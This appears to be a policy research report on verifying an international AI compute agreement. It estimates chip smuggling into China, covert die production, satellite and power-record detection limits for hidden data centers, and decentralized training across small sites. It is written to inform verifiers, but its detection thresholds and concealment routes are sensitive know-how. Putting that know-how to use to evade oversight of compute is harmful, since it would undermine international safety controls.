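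The resale estimate helps a little, because it doesn't depend on what share of smuggling has been detected. Its 90% interval starts above 165,000, which is some reason to doubt that the share is as high as 80%. A total of 1.3 million is well within the interval, so the estimate counts more against a small total than a large one.

The Megaspeed case could raise or lower the diversion estimate. If Nvidia has indeed found all the chips, the estimate falls by roughly 30%. But Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all 12 cases in the database combined. It is unclear how many of these chips overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the report is accurate and the overlap is small, the known allegations total almost 400,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000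 for all smuggling through 2025. In that case, either most smuggling is already known or the total is far larger than the median.

### Comparing the estimate with other evidence

In June 2025, CNAS published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

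| Median estimate | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Most of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100, and counts each as about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The three groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers from CNAS.

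Customs records are more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. Not every server contains AI chips, and two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. Still, a gap this large through one country makes a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e more believable.

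Searching for individual shipments turns up far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found trade records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's median count. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and smugglers don't usually name them on customs forms. It considers its totals almost certainly too low.

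Seizures also recover little. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million in June 2026 (the headline uses Singapore dollars). In October, Malaysia stopped another shipment, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two shipments are worth less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. These small seizures are compatible with a detected share of 25%, because that share includes shipments that investigators learn about only after the chips have arrived.

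The newest kind of evidence comes from AI models' published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 contain numerical traces matching Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies match the H100's generation. The traces show what type of chip was used, but not how many or where, so the companies may have rented the chips abroad. The method would also be of little use against a state that kept its model secret.

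### Would a treaty do better than export controls?

If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, manufacturers added roughly 12 million that year. Epoch AI's figure for 2025, 480,000 H100e smuggled into China, would be 4% of that. If compute grows 2.6-fold again in 2026 and the same share is smuggled, smuggling would total about 1.3 million H100e that year.

A treaty verifier should be able to do much better than 4%. American officials have had to enforce the controls from outside China, usually after the seller had lost track of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site is sufficient with today's supply chain, since governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. They add that stealing chips in transit gets easier when a violation requires only a few of them.

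If tracking of this kind cut leakage to a tenth of the recent rate, or 0.4%, about 50,000 H100e would still escape from a year of production like 2025, enough to repeat GPT-5's training in five or six weeks. But the loss would be fairly easy to notice. If 0.4% of the chips on a manufacturer's register were missing, inspectors who checked about 750 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The tenfold improvement is a guess, because no government has run such a system. If the agreement stopped production instead of tracking it, there would be no new chips to divert, and smugglers would have to steal from monitored sites.

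Export enforcement has already tightened somewhat. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Several of the alleged smuggling routes ran through these countries. Smugglers may move to other countries, as they have before, and under a treaty they could use any country that didn't join. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong.

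Most of the smugglers in the known cases were traders working for profit, though some sold to official customers. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a Californian businessman with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. An FBI official alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that the businessman had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. A state that organised the smuggling itself could pay any price, use its intelligence services and protect the people involved from prosecution.

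A government breaking a treaty could also hide much of the evidence behind today's estimates. Dealers would stop advertising if resale became a crime or a state secret. The Malaysian discrepancy is visible only because Chinese customs officers recorded the servers, which they had no reason to hide, and the government could tell them to stop. The detected share could therefore be lower than 25%, even though the verifier would have more legal powers.

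But a state has more to lose from each discovery than traders do. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling by traders, the rest still reaches its buyers, and new traders soon replace those who are caught. A treaty verifier might need only one proven case to establish a violation. Suppose a government used ten smuggling channels, each with an independent 25% chance of discovery. The chance that all ten stayed secret would be under 6%. The government would probably blame private criminals, however, so the verifier would also have to show who had ordered the chips.

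Discovery can also come late. The Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025, but the indictment describing them became public only in March 2026, although officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before that. At the prices in the case, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100e. A single cluster of that size could complete more than four training runs as large as GPT-5's in ten months.

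As far as anyone knows, the smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, often a few hundred at a time. A government that wanted to use them together would have to collect them, but it would have time to do so before an agreement took effect, so past smuggling matters more for the first declaration than for what happens afterwards. Smuggling at the scale seen so far would supply less than half of the 1.5 million H100e that the AI Futures Project thinks a covert Chinese project could acquire.

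### Making chips in secret

A state that couldn't smuggle enough chips might try to make them. Production starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A packaging plant joins the dies to adjacent stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory.

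A secret production line would need all of these steps, and for frontier chips each step depends on a handful of companies. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is about the size of a bus, and specialists from its manufacturer help keep it running. Memory and packaging need their own large, clean factories, with skilled staff and a steady supply of unusual materials. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret plants for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because of their complexity and size, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years.

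That conclusion is convincing for a secret plant, but it applies less to two easier routes. A state can get dies from a foreign factory under a false name, or it can take them from a known domestic factory and leave them out of the records.

Huawei has apparently benefited from the first route on a very large scale. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the company since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's AI processors. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that officials estimated Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such dies through intermediaries. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and delivers about 0.8 H100e, so 2 million dies are enough for a million chips, or about 800,000 H100e, before packaging losses.

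That is more than the median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China through 2025. The two figures shouldn't be added to the national total, because analysts already count the Ascend chips as Chinese production. The case shows that tracking has to start with the die. The factory had an exact count of the dies it made, though it was wrong about the customer. A verifier who counted only finished chips and servers leaving Taiwan would have missed all of them.

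As a rough calculation for the second route, suppose a plant gets 30 working dies from each wafer and uses two in each chip, which is worth 0.8 H100e. Each wafer then yields 12 H100e, and 100,000 H100e would take about 8,300 wafers. A plant that processes 20,000 wafers a month would have to divert 3.5% of a year's output. Inspectors who relied on the plant's own count of failed dies could easily miss that, since failure rates vary and outsiders don't know them. They would need to count the wafers going in and account for every die, good or rejected, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

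Such a plant doesn't need the newest lithography. Chinese manufacturers already make dies for Huawei with older deep-ultraviolet machines, though at higher cost and with more defects. Memory is currently the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Undeclared dies are useless without memory, so a verifier who tracked the output of the three leading memory makers could limit secret production even without access to every chip plant. If a Chinese company produced high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, much of that limit would disappear.

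China is also developing its own lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype, which filled nearly an entire factory floor, could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though a team copying a known design should be faster.

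The prototype was finished in early 2025, but the project stayed out of the news for most of a year afterwards, though foreign intelligence services may have known about it sooner. One machine would not amount to a secret chip industry, but if China learned to build many of them, the verifier could no longer rely on ASML's sales records to show where advanced chips could be made.

The judgment that secret plants are infeasible would also weaken if a violation came to require less compute, because a state could then manage with simpler chips from a smaller plant. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the plant would still be larger and easier to find than the data center its chips were meant for. That comparison holds for a secret plant, but not for a declared one that openly makes phone processors and secretly makes AI dies. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as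 well as chips. Tracking older lithography machines would have to start with an inventory, because China already has a great many of them.

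## How large must a hidden data center be before it is noticed?

A state needs a building, a power supply and cooling to run chips that it has kept back, smuggled in or made in secret. The cooling is necessary because chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat day and night, and most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

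The limit researchers quote most often for the size of a hidden data center is 10 MW, which comes from a test of recognising data centers in photographs. Finding one without knowing where to look is much harder, so the practical limit for an unannounced site is probably a good deal higher.

### What a satellite can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping AI data centers lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. Even where the substation is inside its own building, as in much of China, the cables leaving it are visible.

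The cooling units also give a rough idea of how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI's researchers count them and note features such as the number and size of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then supplies the capacity of each unit:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. The model's estimates were closer where the researchers had another figure to compare, at between 77% and 118% of that figure, though they had tuned the model partly on the same cases.

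On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. That is well above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten used for their chip accounting. The rest isn't necessarily hard to find, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and on those that opened in 2024 or later.

Their searches usually start from a lead, such as a news report, a company announcement or a building permit. For example, they first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They searched images of one county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

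Data centers are much harder to find without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centers in the first place. Even very large buildings can look too generic to identify. A May 2024 image of Ajman in the United Arab Emirates shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which were not enough to identify it as a data center site. Five months later a company announced that it was building a 100 MW data center there.

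### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer would see at three sizes of data center. At 10,000 H100e, the site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building itself can be only roughly 2,000 square metres. An array of tall cooling towers beside a building that small would stand out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

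It wouldn't be unique, however. A 2018 government survey counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, nearly all of them in the smaller group, so the 3% with a cooling tower still number roughly 175,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a data center's towers to stand on the ground and be taller than the units on ordinary roofs, which should rule out most of these. A program would have to distinguish data centers from ordinary buildings very reliably to produce a list of suspects short enough to inspect.

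Air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use, can cool a data center of 1,000 H100e. A data center of 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Visible cooling | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
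| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | up to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column come originally from Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey *Compute at Scale*, which probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Even so, they show why 10 MW is a useful dividing line. Ten teams that each inspected three sites a week could visit 1,325 data centers in less than a year, but would need up to 20 years to visit 30,000.

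Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. They still show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The evidence for a detection limit of 10 MW comes from a single experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published the *Data Center Classifier*, a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

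Four sites are a very small sample. A program that could recognise half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites, which matters just as much. If there were 20, detecting every one would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's actual size limit could be anywhere in that range.

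No one was trying to hide these data centers, and Clymer must have known where they were to score the program. A verifier searching a whole country would also face false alarms, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report. Suppose a country has 500,000 buildings of a plausible size and the program wrongly flags 1% of them. The verifier would then have to rule out 5,000 buildings, perhaps to find one hidden data center.

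Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on one analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods, so the limit could be lower. But the experience of people who search for data centers suggests that it is higher. Epoch AI warns that it may have missed many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute, and the Federation of American Scientists restricts its advice to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. At one kilowatt per chip, 100 MW is enough for 100,000 H100s.

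### Heat and electricity

A thermal satellite records the heat that a building gives off, so it can show whether a suspect site is running. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. In December 2025, the thermal imaging company SatVu (2025) released an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. The image clearly shows that the cooling systems and substations are running. But the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, whose machines produce as much heat as AI chips of the same power, so a thermal image can't show what the computers inside are calculating.

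Electricity records have a similar weakness, because many other customers share a data center's pattern of power use. A data center draws about the same amount at all hours, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW, the false matches include cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets, and at 100 kW, millions of customers have comparable loads.

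Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining power records with images because the two kinds of evidence are independent. The combination should eliminate most false matches. A paper mill draws steady power but doesn't look like a data center, and an office building may have large chillers but uses less electricity at night. Cryptocurrency mines would remain, because they look like data centers and draw power like them, so someone has to inspect them from the inside. This is manageable, since the whole United States has 137 such mines.

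A foreign verifier may not get the power records, since they come from utilities that the suspected state can control. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as one way to obtain them. A site that generates its own electricity leaves no utility record, and legal data centers are increasingly generating their own.

On-site generators, though, can be seen without access to the site or its electricity bills. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, more than twice the 15 for which the company had been offered permits. Local residents complained and xAI began removing the extra turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

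### What the images revealed at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which estimated the compute at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, largely from satellite images. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers are often more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so they need much more cooling.

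Outside the northern zone, four buildings appeared complete, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Cottier and Bye judged that three of them were running, based on clues such as water vapour above a cooling tower in one image and coloured ghost images of the fans in another. The ghost images appear when the blades are turning.

The chip count is inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales, because the chips themselves couldn't be seen, and it assumes that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. The estimate is 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide because the last steps of the calculation depend on things that satellite images can't show.

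The estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger site depends partly on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a record of the site's development, assumes that servers occupy about 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e, 26,000 more than the estimate. Although the site is already known, only an inspector inside could tell the difference.

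Horinger is still good evidence that China would struggle to build a new campus of this size unobserved. Land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building started operating in June 2025, so a verifier would have had 20 months to notice the construction. But Huawei did not try to hide the campus. The work began with an official ceremony, and company documents describe the AI servers. The study shows how much outsiders can learn about a large site once they know where it is.

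### Sites that somebody wants to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that a state actively conceals. In their judgment, which isn't based on measurement, a site at the upper end would be difficult but not impossible to conceal. They name active concealment as one of the least investigated parts of their analysis, and their main evidence on satellite detection, Clymer's classifier, has no bearing on it.

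Existing buildings are probably the main reason for doubt. A state that moves chips into one avoids most of the construction, which is the phase satellites record best. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers can occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings and may lack the distinctive features of a large campus. The building might already be a data center. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and in 2024 more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. At such a site, ordinary data center work would explain the chillers, the generators and the steady power draw.

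Cooling equipment isn't a completely reliable sign either. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. This design should become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

A verifier can use archived satellite images from before the agreement to spot cooling units or generators added since. If the cooling equipment is visible, the verifier can also estimate the most power the computers inside could use, without relying on the owner's claims. Baker and colleagues recommend examining suppliers' records, because a data center needs many specialised components besides chips. For known data centers, Baker proposes design information verification, a method from nuclear inspections in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. This could reveal a secret room full of chips. A second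 type of inspection would look for undeclared items in the ordinary server rooms.

More unusual locations, such as the seabed, seem less promising for a cheater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100e underwater. It finds that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat of a working site in most open coastal waters, but that building the site would be conspicuous. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. A verifier could track those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the data center's hulls.

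Repairs would be another problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians must fix many faults in large clusters in person, and regular visits by ship would be visible too. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely choices, because staff can reach the machines and deliveries look normal. However, they think such sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once running. For underground sites, Koopmanschap and Barten mention seismic sensors, which can detect vibration from fans and compressors. These sensors must be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

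### Should a verifier track chips or look for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could rely on finding buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, their example, needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal it. They reject the suggestion by Wasil and colleagues that power use could help expose secret data centers. They expect that a state with the chips could probably hide each such cluster, and that several clusters might train a model together.

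Their second argument is that finding a data center would not show whether it contains AI chips. Most data centers contain none, and some run a government's classified networks. A rule that opened every site above 5 MW to inspectors so they could check for AI chips would cause a lot of political trouble. Tracking the chips would show directly where they are, and fewer than 20 factories make them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring both data centers and chips, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

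The 5,000-chip claim is plausible but untested. At 6 MW, the cluster falls into a gap in Clymer's sample. The largest site the program missed was smaller than that, and it missed none above 10 MW. The arguments about factories and political access are stronger, and for new chips they seem decisive.

Chip tracking is much less useful for chips that left the factory before tracking began. The verifier has to find the site where those chips are running or find someone who knows about it. A rival state can also search by satellite without anyone's permission, so it can begin before there is an agreement.

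Building detection is most useful for limiting the size of any one site. It probably can't find a 6 MW cluster in an old factory, but it has a good chance of finding a new campus like Horinger. To avoid this, a state hiding several hundred thousand H100e would have to divide them among many sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images in a similar way. According to Wasil and colleagues, it checks them against states' declarations and uses them to plan inspections.

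### The same power supports more compute every year

Satellites and power records measure a data center's power use, but an agreement would probably limit compute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site that stayed just below 10 MW could hold about two and a half times as much compute after two years.

Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the effect. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026 and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts would go from supporting about 8,400 H100e to about 23,000. These are averages over old and new buildings, and the individual buildings differ much more:

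| Site | In operation | H100e per 10 MW | Power for 100,000 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omaha, first building | April 2024 | 5,100 | 198 MW |
| Omaha, third building | June 2026 | 14,000 | 71 MW |
| Omaha, fifth building (projected) | July 2028 | 51,000 | 20 MW |
| Horinger, three buildings | August 2026 | 4,800 | 210 MW |

Scher and colleagues call a cluster of 100,000 H100e hard to hide. It would need nearly 200 MW with Google's 2024 chips but about 20 MW with its 2028 chips, twice the 10 MW at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. The last Omaha figure is uncertain because in May 2026 Google had only cleared the land for the fifth building. All these figures leave out electricity for cooling, which typically adds 20% to 40% at peak.

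A state that has only Chinese chips benefits much less from the trend. For the next building at Horinger, due in early 2028, Epoch AI projects 37,000 H100e on 135 MW. That is about 2,700 H100e per 10 MW, less than in the buildings already there. If the projection is right, hiding a given amount of compute on Huawei's new chips would take more power than it does today.

Chips also don't become more efficient after a state hides them. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW, including servers and network equipment, and the same chips would still need about that much in 2030. A state could use newer chips to make its hidden sites smaller only if it kept getting them past the verifier's tracking.

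## Could chips scattered over many small sites train a large model?

A state that can't hide one large data center might spread its chips over many small ones. Training a large model this way would be difficult because the chips would have to exchange enormous amounts of data over ordinary internet connections.

In each step of training, the chips process different pieces of text, and each chip works out how the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) should change to reduce its errors. This list of changes, called the gradient, has as many numbers as the model. The chips then average their gradients and apply the result, so they all start the next step with the same model.

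Data centers use links of 400 gigabits per second or more to average updates between chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that one round of averaging for DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the roughly 235,000 rounds the model needed would take about 5,000 years. Moving data limits training even inside the best data centers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the largest run developers could complete efficiently in three months is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

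### Averaging less often

The usual remedy is to let each site work alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave every site a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each site trains its copy for many steps before the sites combine their results:

new shared model = old shared model − step size × average of (old shared model − each site's copy)

All sites then continue from the new shared model. The full method also adds momentum, meaning each update carries over part of the previous one. With eight sites, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

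Later versions have cut the traffic in other ways. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), sites send only part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travel, and round each number they send to four bits. Some methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

Averaging less often lets the chips spend more time computing but makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight sites with 100 Mbps links. The chips were computing 36% of the time when the sites averaged every 100 steps, and 85% when they averaged every 1,000. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2.

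Quality also falls as the number of sites grows, because copies trained on different data drift apart and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation gives a factor of six at 10,000 sites. Larger models seem to lose less quality. The main evidence for this is in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this perhaps the most important property of these methods, since it suggests that they could remain effective as models grow.

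The penalty depends heavily on the optimizer, the rule each site uses to turn gradients into changes to the model's weights. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million parameters as 96 separate copies (*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, 2026). With AdamW, the optimizer in the original DiLoCo, the model's loss (its average prediction error) was 12% higher than in ordinary training. With SPlus, a newer optimizer, it was 2.1% higher.

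Despite these small percentages, the AdamW model ended up worse than a conventionally trained model a third its size that used about an eighth of the compute. By the same comparison, the SPlus penalty is equivalent to needing about 1.6 times as much compute. Research is moving quickly, and *SPICE* (2026), from November, describes another method that limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

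### What the simulator estimates

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how large a model a developer could train while keeping every site below the registration limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The simulator allows each site up to 16 H100e and a 100 Mbps connection. Training can last at most 740 days, a limit that comes from a formula for the longest worthwhile run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of investment)

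At current growth rates, a training run longer than about 4.5 months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow annual growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment, which would make a two-year run worthwhile.

Scattering the chips wastes some of their work. The simulator expresses this as an efficiency η between 0 and 1, the product of up to four factors:

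η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from averaging only once every *H* steps, usually 2–10%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates, about 1% at 150-fold compression.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most runs.
- η_act applies only when a model is too large for one site, so that several sites each hold a part and pass intermediate results to each other in compressed form.

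Multiplying the FLOP the network performs by η gives the local-equivalent compute, the amount one well-connected cluster would need to do the same training.

A second adjustment is for model size. A small site has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is ideal. The factor χ measures how much compute this wastes, based on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for the best balance between model size and data:

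quality-adjusted compute = FLOP performed × η × χ

The table shows the cheapest configuration Rahman found for each target. GPT-4 is OpenAI's 2023 model, and Llama 3.1-405B is a 2024 model from Meta. The costs cover hardware only.

| Target | Sites | H100e | Cost | η | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
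| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 | $91 million | 0.26 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 9,850 | $441 million | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 46,080 | $2.3 billion | 0.42 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

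The local-equivalent column is best for judging whether a developer could break a compute threshold. It slightly understates the compute that would count, since a threshold would normally include every operation, even wasted ones. The quality-adjusted column better indicates how capable the model would be.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, actual and quality-adjusted compute are the same. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer gets a model only as good as one from a well-balanced run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one cluster, about what GPT-4 took. Moving from the 10²⁵ row to the 10²⁶ row multiplies the cost by 124 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for mild cases, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The 10²⁶ run is not a mild case, however, because it uses 51 times the ideal amount of data.

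Most rows also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, two sites would fall short of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

### How much of this has anyone demonstrated?

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best real test, a run that trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and an average of 17 sites took part at a time, with a maximum of 20. The sites spent 70 seconds exchanging updates after every 20 minutes of computing, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They compressed the updates more than 146-fold, so Rahman raised the simulator's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold.

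Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centers on nearly twice as many tokens. It did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (67.1% against 65.6%), but worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Rahman says this validates the simulator's predictions at the 72-billion-parameter scale. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the two models were trained on different data with different recipes, and Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

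The run confirms that a large model can be trained over slow links with heavy compression, but it is much weaker evidence that training would work across hundreds of tiny sites. Its links were faster than Rahman's, at up to 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. Each site was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 20 H100e, so every site would have had to register under MIRI's draft.

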